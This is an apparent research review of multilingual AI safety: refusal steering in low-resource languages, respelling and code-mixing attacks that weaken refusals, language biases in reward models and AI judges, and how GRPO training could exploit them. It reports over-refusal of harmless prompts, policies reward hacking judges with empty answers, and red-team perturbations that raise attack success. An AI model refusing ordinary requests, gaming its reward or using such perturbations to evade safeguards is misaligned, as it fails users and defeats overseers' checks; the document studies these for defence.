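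To limit over-refusal, Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that read the model's activations. It added the direction when a prompt looked harmful and removed it when the prompt looked harmless. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The table shows average refusal rates across six of those languages.

| Model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
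|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

Refusals of harmful prompts rose far more than refusals of harmless ones, so the activations must have contained usable information that the models were not using. This is the strongest evidence for the idea that models often detect harm without refusing. It may overstate how well they detect it, though, because the harmless prompts came from a general instruction dataset and probably differed from the harmful ones in topic and style. *Minionese* used matched pairs, which remove many of those cues, and this may be why its probes did much worse in Yoruba.

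In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier missed the harmful prompt. But in Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had caught the prompt and added the direction, so something other than a weak signal along this direction must be preventing those refusals.

The English refusal direction doesn't transfer to every language and model. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) added it to prompts in Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers. Mistral 7B then refused 75 percentage points more harmful requests, while refusing 6% of harmless ones. Llama 3 8B refused every harmless request. In Arabic, adding the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests by 20 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 10 in Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues saw no such drop, so the result may depend on the model or layer. Faruna also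 found that many apparent refusals by the smaller models only expressed uncertainty about the language, so the true gain in Mistral 7B is at most 75 points.

A different intervention switches off individual neurons, the small computing units in a network. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified neurons that seemed specific to safety. Switching them off in Qwen3 8B raised the average attack success rate by about 26%, while switching off a comparison set made little difference, so these neurons help cause refusals. The paper also found fewer of them in lower-resource languages and attributes those languages' weaker safety to the shortage, but that link is only a correlation. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), fine-tuning less than 1% of a model's parameters, chosen from pathways that languages share, increased refusals in lower-resource languages.

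All these experiments need access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't repeat them on closed systems such as Claude or GPT. They cover only open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Do languages share a refusal direction?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, seem to contradict the finding that languages share a refusal direction. They compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in small open models. For each language, they computed the difference d between the average harmful and harmless activations. They then measured how much of the English difference r it retained:

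retained share = (r · d) / (r · r)

In the two-dimensional example, r is (3, 4). Language A has d = (2, 2) and retains 14/25, or 56%. Language B has d = (2, −1.5) and retains nothing.

In the study's main results, 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model retained less than 10% of the English difference, and six of those had slightly negative values. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit the local culture barely changed these figures.

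Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not intervene on the activations. They also name tokenization as a possible confounder. The tokenizer splits Amharic words into many fragments, which could distort the activations before any signal about harm forms.

Much of the apparent conflict may come from the choice of prompts. Before computing each language's direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, while Oppong and colleagues averaged all the harmful prompts. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful Hausa prompts, and these shift its activations exactly as harmful English prompts do, while the other 90% produce no shift along the English direction. The retained share is then 100% when averaging only the refused prompts, but 10% when averaging all of them. So a model could have the same refusal mechanism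 in Hausa as in English but rarely activate it.

Results also differed between languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the earlier study, and repeats that study's procedure with Qwen2.5 14B in three more languages. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. The refusal mechanism can therefore work even in languages where the model rarely refuses.

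Directions from the other languages transferred less evenly. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance with harmful English requests from 5% to 93%, but removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%. Ivanova concludes that directions from poorly protected languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language. The Tajik results are less clear-cut. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian.

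The similarity between languages also depends on the layer measured. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted it, but resembled it more at layers 35 to 40. The retained shares in Oppong and colleagues' main results all come from layer 16, so they could understate a signal that is strongest at another layer.

### Unfamiliar tokens

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, tend to break words in low-resource languages into more pieces than they do English words. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesizes that this fragmentation makes it harder for a model to apply what it learned about refusing.

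The cleanest way to test whether unfamiliar tokens weaken refusals is to split the same text into different tokens. For example, a tokenizer might normally treat "kitchen" as one token, but a researcher can feed the model "kit" and "chen" instead. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) used such alternative splits and found that safety training failed to carry over, so unfamiliar tokens can weaken refusals by themselves. It is still unclear how much they contribute to the gap between English and Zulu, because translation also changes the words and grammar.

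The evidence is weaker for mixed and romanized text. *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) studied Hindi-English prompts in Latin letters, with some sensitive words respelled by sound, as words often are in text messages. The paper used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to a refusal by Llama 3 8B. The sensitive words contributed strongly in standard spelling, but the respelled words broke into unfamiliar fragments that contributed little.

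When the respelled prompts had no added jailbreak text, 95% of Llama's answers were relevant, excluding refusals. Weak comprehension therefore can't explain most of its failures, though it may matter more for an early Gemma model, whose figure was 65%. Aswal and Jaiswal argue that pretraining exposes models to informal spellings that safety training leaves out.

The token analysis covers only one model and only prompts for which respelling had made the attack more successful. It shows that the sensitive words lost influence when refusals failed, but not that one caused the other. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) found a similar correlation in text that mixed English with Bengali or Hindi, where harmful words also lost influence.

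Changing the tokens can also make a word harder to understand, so the token and comprehension explanations overlap. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested how well models understood derogatory Bangla. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b passed 79% of the tests in Bangla script and 96% in Latin letters, probably because romanized Bangla was more common in the online text it was trained on. But inserting spaces into one romanized slur cut the models' pass rate on it from 100% to zero, because they no longer recognized the word. If a model failed to refuse a request containing that altered word, the cause might be this failure to recognize it rather than a gap in safety training.

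## Do reward models and AI judges score the same answer differently by language?

Reward models and AI judges often score the same content differently in different languages, sometimes by enough to change whether an answer passes a filter. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that one reward model accepted 23% of a set of answers in English and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian.

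The direction of the bias depends on how researchers measure it. Evaluators that score one answer at a time tend to score more leniently in languages with less training data, while AI judges that compare an English answer with one in another language often choose the English one.

The usual check on an evaluator is pairwise accuracy, or how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. Low pairwise accuracy can show that an evaluator handles a language poorly, but the measure can't detect a language offset, which is a shift in scores due to language alone.

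### Accuracy outside English

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH*, a benchmark that later studies reuse, by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. RewardBench is a set of English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They had people check the translations and remove problem items, which left about 2,870 pairs per language, covering chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning.

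All the evaluators tested were less accurate on average outside English, by about 3 points for AI judges and more than 8 for reward models. The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate judge, ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. That of URM-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model, ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Its average loss outside English was 20.8 points in chat but only 3.4 in safety, so an overall score would be a poor guide to where it was unreliable.

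*Lost in Translation* (2026) found a similar gap in judges that evaluate images as well as text. On questions about charts, 13 of 15 models were most accurate in English, and 10 were least accurate in Kazakh.

Hong, Lee and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024). They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained a separate reward model for each language, including English, and tested the models on translations of RewardBench. In all four translated languages, the English-trained model beat the model trained in the test language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. An earlier paper, *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), also found that a reward model trained in one language could improve a policy's summaries and dialogue in another.

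Much of the advantage that Hong and colleagues found for English-trained reward models came from reasoning questions, which include programming. When tested in Chinese, these models scored 17 to 27 points higher than Chinese-trained ones on reasoning but 11 to 14 points lower on ordinary chat. Averaged over the three categories other than reasoning, they scored 2 to 3 points lower. Machine translation may have damaged the code and mathematics in the Chinese training data, in which case the experiment partly compared clean data with damaged data.

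When Hong and colleagues tested existing evaluators, the reward model ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 90.4% in English to 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. English comparisons may therefore transfer well enough to be the best available training data for a Chinese reward model, yet still leave it much less accurate in Chinese than in English.

Translation quality affects these figures too. GPT-4o scored 72.1% in Chinese on Hong and colleagues' translation and 79.8% on Gureja and colleagues' translation. The two teams may have used different GPT-4o releases or settings, but the gap of nearly 8 points is as large as many of the losses that studies attribute to the evaluator.

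### Agreement on the same items

An evaluator could be right 80% of the time in both English and Hebrew but make its mistakes on different items. Gureja and colleagues therefore compared each evaluator's choices in English with its choices on the same items in other languages. They used Cohen's kappa, calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the mistakes in English and Hebrew were unrelated, the choices would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they actually matched 80% of the time, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

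No evaluator's choices agreed perfectly across languages, and the more accurate evaluators weren't always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% accuracy and Llama 3 70B 71.8%, but Llama's choices were more consistent. Most disagreements were in chat, where there is often no objectively correct answer.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five AI judges in 25 languages on tasks including question answering, mathematics and summarization. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of judgements, and reported an average of about 0.3. Agreement was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

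A kappa of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds here, because Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct reference answers. A good judge should accept nearly all of them in every language, so the agreement expected by chance is very high and a few errors can produce a low kappa. The table shows two judges on the same reading-comprehension questions. The last column comes from rearranging the kappa formula.

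| Judge | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | about 96% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | about 91% |

GPT-4o had the higher kappa, but GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict across languages more often. Kappa is therefore a poor way to rank judges that accept different shares of answers. Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake in every language, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out.

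*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four AI judges on 419 pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts on Chinese or mixed text differed from those on the English text, and all four judges were most accurate in English.

### Why pairwise accuracy misses an offset

Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of an answer's quality, q, and a language offset, b. When it compares answers A and B in the same language, the offset cancels:

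(q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B

The ranking is the same whether the offset b is 0 or 8. But b doesn't cancel when a developer applies one cutoff to every language, for example to filter out unsafe answers.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues give an example from the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B, using the prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better answer challenged the premise, and the worse one accepted it. The model ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same cutoff excluded it in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

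To see how common this was, they tested four reward models and four AI judges on English RewardBench and 22 of its translations in M-RewardBench. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges' average ratings ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. M-Prometheus, the only judge trained specifically to evaluate many languages, varied even more in chat, from 2.59 in Italian to 3.75 in Hindi.

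Each reward model has its own scale, so Zhou, Resck and colleagues standardized the scores before averaging them. Greek had the highest average score and English the lowest. The scores had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.81 with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, so languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. The relationship was weaker for the AI judges.

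They then set a single cutoff at the median score for each evaluator and category. With that cutoff, reward models' acceptance rates differed by up to 43 points between the most and least favoured languages, and by up to 34 points even among results with pairwise accuracy above 95%.

The paper's abstract reports that the evaluators achieved above 90% accuracy, but only one of the eight averaged above 90% in chat and safety. The others averaged between 80.0% and 88.5%, and URM-Llama-3.1-8B ranked only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly. Pairwise accuracy would have given some warning about these evaluators, but not about their offsets.

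Zhou, Resck and colleagues also tested two models they call "frontier judges", GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B. Acceptance gaps were 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges now available.

The 23 languages also don't include any as poorly resourced as Zulu or Yoruba, in which models refused harmful requests least reliably. The correlation with web text may not extend to languages with so few resources.

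### Flawed answers and good answers

Zhou, Resck and colleagues calculated the study's offsets from the worse answer in each pair because the better answers tended to bunch near the top of the scale. The results might therefore reflect a reduced ability to detect flaws rather than a bonus for every answer in a language.

The two possibilities can look identical when researchers score only flawed answers. Suppose a judge gives these ratings:

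| Answer | English | Hindi, with a constant offset | Hindi, with flaws and merits harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Flawed | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The flawed answer scores half a point higher in Hindi whether the judge adds a constant offset to every Hindi score or is less able to tell good answers from flawed ones. The good answer gains half a point in the first case and loses half a point in the second. The judge still ranks the good answer above the flawed one in both cases.

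Evaluators may be worse at telling good answers from bad in some languages, which could partly explain why the study's results differ from earlier ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes previous work, including Fu and Liu's, as finding lower scores for lower-resource languages. Fu and Liu scored only correct answers, and a judge that understands less would be expected to give those lower scores. The reward models' scores also varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as they would if the models distinguished answers less sharply in those three languages.

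In reinforcement learning, a policy could gain from switching languages regardless of answer quality if the reward model scores the new language higher by a constant amount. If the reward model is instead worse at telling good answers from bad in that language, only the policy's weak answers would gain.

Two other features of the study make it harder to tell what caused the shifts. Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated, but Gureja and colleagues translated it using Google Translate with human checks, so translation may have hidden some flaws. The AI judges also received their scoring instructions in the language of the answer, so part of the shift in their ratings could come from the translated instructions. The reward models received no instructions.

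### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that evaluators score more generously when they are less certain. To measure a reward model's uncertainty, they took the language model it was built from and calculated how improbable that model found each answer:

NLL = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Across the 23 languages, average negative log-likelihood (NLL) and average score had a correlation of 0.81. A higher total NLL means a less predictable answer.

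The paper used total "uncertainty" because the average per token barely differed between languages. For URM-Llama-3.1-8B, the total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the averages per token were 33.97 and 33.52. These figures imply about 278 tokens per answer in Hebrew and 107 in English. Almost all of the difference in total "uncertainty" therefore comes from the number of tokens, and the reward model might simply favour answers that split into more tokens.

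The averages are also implausibly high. Guessing at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give an average of about 12, and a working language model should average far less. The calculation may contain an error, at least for this model.

Measures that don't use token probabilities provide better support. Zhou, Resck and colleagues had two AI judges each evaluate every answer five times, then measured how much the five judgements disagreed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement received higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.

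Still, uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the language of an answer helped predict its score in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category even after accounting for NLL. The relationship between NLL and score could also reverse between categories within the same language. In all 23 languages, URM-Llama-3.1-8B gave less predictable answers lower scores on hard chat questions but higher scores on safety questions.

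### Separate cutoffs and mixed text

An obvious remedy is to estimate each language's offset and subtract it. Zhou, Resck and colleagues calculated the offset as

b(language) = average score in that language − average score in all languages

and subtracted it from every score. This is equivalent to using a separate cutoff for each language. The average acceptance gap for reward models fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The paper's figure of a 60.9% reduction is the average of the reductions in 16 separate tests. The researchers estimated the offsets from the same answers they used to measure the improvement, so the correction might work less well on new ones.

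Some of the remaining gap arises because scores vary more in some languages than in others. If English scores vary more than Hindi scores, giving both languages the same average won't make equal shares of their answers pass a cutoff. Changing the language also raises or lowers some answers' scores more than others. This unevenness accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores, and no single adjustment per language could remove it.

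The correction also relies on every language having the same answers. In ordinary use, a policy's Hindi answers might be worse than its English ones, and subtracting the difference in average scores would then hide that difference in quality.

Mixed-language text creates another problem, because using separate cutoffs for each language requires knowing which language a text is in. Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content from the safety items inside English wording, and a widely available language detector labelled 44% of the resulting prompts as English. Skywork-LLaMA-8B had a cutoff of −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi, each chosen to accept 50% of answers in that language. With the lower English cutoff, acceptance for the mislabelled prompts rose to 75%.

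This shows that separate cutoffs can fail on mixed text, but the effect across all the mixed prompts would be smaller. If the other 56% still had an acceptance rate of 50%, the overall rate would be about 61%. The paper gives no acceptance rate for the mislabelled prompts under the Hindi cutoff, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the wrong cutoff and how much from the effect of mixing on the scores. Higher acceptance also isn't always dangerous, because the safety category includes harmless prompts for which the worse answer is a needless refusal.

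### Judges that compare two languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer English when comparing two answers in different languages. They used multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. They had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and instructed them to ignore the language of the answers.

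The researchers measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili, a 20-point preference for English. It would choose the English answer 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, or 60% overall. An unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time.

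When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers. When it was in the other language, Aya Expanse almost always showed a preference for English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the language of the question, and some others varied by language. The researchers showed most judges each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. They tested GPT-5.1 in only one order, so its results are less reliable.

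Unfamiliarity with a language explained only part of the preference. Judges slightly favoured answers with lower perplexity, meaning the words were more predictable to the model. But the answer's language still helped predict the choice after accounting for perplexity, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

Forcing AI judges to pick a winner may exaggerate a weak preference. When Yin gave judges two answers that were translations of each other, the judges usually declared a tie. When they did choose, they favoured Chinese more often than English. This test covered only one language pair, but it shows that a preference for English isn't universal.

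### Changing only the language of the answer

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* and *Fairness or Fluency?* can both be right because they make different comparisons. Suppose a judge gives three equally good answers these scores:

| Prompt | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 3.2 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 3.7 |
| Hindi | English | 3.9 |

Zhou, Resck and colleagues translated the prompt and answer together, which corresponds to the first two rows. That comparison would show the judge scoring half a point higher in Hindi. But a policy in training can't change the language of its prompt. For a Hindi prompt, it can only choose between the last two rows, where the English answer scores higher. The offsets in their study therefore don't show which answer language would earn a policy a higher score.

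Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, kept each prompt in its original language and scored translations of its answer into ten languages. Some reward models scored much more consistently across languages than others. The strongest was fairly consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while two others favoured English answers.

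They also changed either the cultural facts in an answer or surface features such as its language and phrasing. Scores from the best evaluators changed mainly with the facts. Scores from the weaker ones changed more with the surface features, which makes reward hacking possible.

The same study found that M-RewardBench poorly predicts the results of training. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train versions of the same policy with GRPO, then tested the policies on questions about different cultures. A reward model's accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while its accuracy on their own benchmark, which tests knowledge of ten cultures, explained more than 60%.

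Evaluators can also treat dialects of one language differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) used software to rewrite RewardBench texts from what it calls White Mainstream English into African American Language, then tested 17 reward models on both versions. Average accuracy was 4 points lower on the African American Language texts, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in White Mainstream English but an answer giving a PIN in African American Language.

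All 17 reward models also scored the original answers higher than the rewritten ones. Awkward rewriting may explain part of this, since speakers had rated the naturalness of similar rewrites at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues tested the models on pairs of texts written by people, six favoured White Mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference. These results are weak evidence about how the models would score replies in a conversation, because the texts were mostly tweets and the models scored them without a prompt.

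## When would reinforcement learning favour a change of language?

Reinforcement learning favours a change of language when the policy sometimes switches by chance and the switched answers score higher than its other answers to the same prompt. A reward model that scores Hindi conversations generously doesn't necessarily create an incentive to switch. If every answer to a Hindi prompt is in Hindi, they all receive the same bonus, so it doesn't favour any answer over the others. Current evidence suggests that training is more likely to draw policies towards English than towards low-resource languages, even though evaluators often score low-resource languages more leniently.

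### When an offset cancels

An answer's reward can be written as r = q + b, where q is its quality and b is the language offset. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in the group has the same reward offset b, the mean reward also rises by b. The standard deviation and each answer's difference from the mean stay the same, so the offset has no effect.

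The table shows four answers with qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In one case, all four receive an offset of 4. In the other, only the worst answer receives the offset, because it switched language.

| Quality | Advantage, no offset | Reward, all offset | Advantage, all offset | Reward, worst offset | Advantage, worst offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | 5 | −1.34 | 5 | 1.34 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 6 | −0.45 | 2 | −1.34 |
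| 3 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.45 | 3 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 8 | 1.34 | 4 | 0.45 |

Adding 4 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding it only to the worst answer's reward gives rewards of 5, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The worst answer's advantage is then (5 − 3.5) / 1.118 = 1.34, the largest in the group, and training discourages the second-best answer. These figures follow *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which divides by the number of answers when calculating the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less, which would make the top advantage 1.16 but leave the order unchanged.

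The cancellation also occurs outside GRPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that, in the standard formulation of RLHF, adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

An offset that doesn't cancel can matter even if it is tiny, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If eight answers are equally good and one gets a small bonus for its language, that answer's advantage is √7, or 2.65, whether the bonus is 1 point or 0.001. Such ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate that in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. The policy normally learns nothing from those groups. If the reward also included a score that depended slightly on language, language could decide which answers training reinforced.

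Developers can limit this effect by setting a minimum for the standard deviation they divide by. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, used a minimum of 0.05 in one training run of a model covering English and eight Indian languages. With that minimum, a bonus of 0.01 for one answer in eight would produce an advantage of about 0.2 instead of 2.65. In the run's Indian-language instruction task, 39% of the groups with any variation in reward had a standard deviation below the minimum.

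### Three conditions

For training to exploit a language offset, three things must hold:

1. The policy sometimes samples a switched answer.
2. The reward favours that answer over unswitched answers to the same prompt.
3. No other part of the training objective outweighs the gain.

Policies do switch languages without any reward for it. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) describes models answering Arabic prompts entirely in English, or inserting stray foreign lines and words. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Raj and colleagues trained wrote between 93.5% and 99.1% of its answers in the requested script, depending on the language. If a policy switches in a share s of its answers, the chance that a group of G answers contains at least one switch is

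1 − (1 − s)^G

With a switch rate of 3% and groups of 16, the chance that a group contains at least one switched answer is 39%, so training would often have one to reinforce. Real switches probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the figure. If the policy eventually switches in every answer, all the answers in a group share the same offset again and it cancels. Training then stops pushing the policy to switch, but doesn't push it back.

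Whether a switch pays also depends on how much quality the answer loses. An offset of 0.4 makes a switch worthwhile if the answer becomes 0.2 points worse, but not if it becomes 0.6 points worse. An evaluator that is worse at telling good answers from bad in the new language might instead raise a flawed answer's score by 0.5 and lower a good answer's by 0.5. If a share p of the policy's answers are good, the average gain from switching is

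0.5(1 − p) − 0.5p = 0.5 − p

Switching then pays only on prompts where the policy answers well less than half the time.

The training objective may also include terms that discourage switching. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. In the standard formulation, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose switched answers are as good as the others but have an offset of 0.4, and the policy starts by switching 3% of the time. It would end up switching 63% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 4% with β = 1.

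A language-consistency reward works more directly. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a bonus of 0.1 for keeping to one language. This bonus would outweigh an offset of 0.05 on the same scale, but not one of 0.4.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether developers can predict reward hacking before training from how often a policy produces an exploit and how often the judge rewards it. The exploits were 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems that AI judges sometimes accept as correct, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. One kind was a bare claim of correctness in another language, but this mainly tests whether a judge accepts unsupported claims. The study didn't test language offsets.

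The researchers first gave each judge these empty answers to 471 problems and recorded the false-positive rate, the share it accepted. They then sampled the starting policy to measure its propensity, or how often it produced each pattern. Since each training step used 256 answers, they calculated

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training. In one run, the policy falsely claimed authority for its answer 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, as its higher exposure predicted.

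The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers contained one of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues inserted the patterns into its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%. They rotated the rates across starting policies so that each pattern appeared at all three. This let them vary how often a pattern occurred without changing how often the judge accepted it.

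They ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate checker, hidden from the policy, measured whether answers were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs.

They also ran ten tests for which they recorded their predictions in advance. In four, a rule blocked one pattern. In the other six, they inserted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from one of the simpler predictors. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern exploited.

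| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | One pattern blocked (4) | Two patterns inserted (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This is good evidence that a flaw's danger depends on the policy as well as the judge. But the false-positive rate alone already predicted well which patterns a policy would exploit, with an AUC of 0.937 in the 24 core runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure's main advantage was in predicting which pattern would appear first.

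Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard problems and modified fine-tuning data, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of all answers early in training, so acceptance was rare within a group and an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where most answers were accepted, an accepted exploit received an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A language offset may likewise have the most effect on prompts that the policy answers badly, which could include many prompts in low-resource languages.

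To apply this method to language, a developer could multiply the rate of switching by the average gain in score from switching on the same prompt. The developer may not need to plant language switches in the fine-tuning data, since they already occur in a few percent of some models' answers. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy, for 300 steps, on exploits they already knew about. Exposure also predicted only the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. A rare but well-rewarded switch could similarly replace a common one if the policy kept sampling it.

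The timing of reward hacking also depends on other training choices. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 coding runs and found that a policy with a higher initial rate of hacking could take longer to reach a 50% rate. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt altered the timing even with the same starting policy. More answers per prompt sped up hacking, which fits the formula for sampling a switch. With a switch rate of 1%, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one switch, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

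### Filtering with one cutoff

Some developers instead use a reward model to filter training data, and fine-tune the policy on the answers that score above a cutoff. A shared offset doesn't cancel here. With a cutoff of 4.5, an offset of 4 would let through all four answers in the earlier example, none of which would pass without it.

Filtering with a reward model could greatly change the mix of languages in a dataset. At the acceptance rates that Zhou, Resck and colleagues found for one reward model, filtering 1,000 English answers and 1,000 Ukrainian answers would leave 230 in English and 670 in Ukrainian. Ukrainian's share of the data would rise from 50% to 74%.

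Fine-tuning on this data would probably expose the policy to weak or unsafe Ukrainian answers that the filter should have removed. It wouldn't teach the policy to answer English prompts in Ukrainian, because the Ukrainian answers would still follow Ukrainian prompts. Keeping the best-scoring answer to each prompt would avoid the effect of a score offset shared by all the answers to that prompt, but it could still favour an answer that had switched language.

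### Would lenient scores draw policies into low-resource languages?

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that models in RLHF "may learn to gain higher rewards simply by shifting languages". But their measurements came from translating both the prompt and the answer, and a policy can change only the answer.

Suppose an evaluator's offset has three parts: one for the prompt's language, one for the answer's language, and a penalty when the two don't match. Translating a whole conversation from English to Hindi changes its score by

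(change due to the prompt's language) + (change due to the answer's language)

Answering an English prompt in Hindi changes the score by

(change due to the answer's language) − (mismatch penalty)

If Hindi conversations score 0.5 points higher but 0.4 of that comes from the prompt, answering in Hindi adds only 0.1 points, so a mismatch penalty of 0.3 would make switching to Hindi lower the score by 0.2 points. If the full 0.5 points came from the answer, switching could raise the score despite the penalty.

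The few studies that compare answers in different languages to the same prompt, including those by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, more often find a preference for English. In the training run that Raj and colleagues examined, answers in Latin script also tended to receive higher rewards than answers in Indian scripts to the same prompts.

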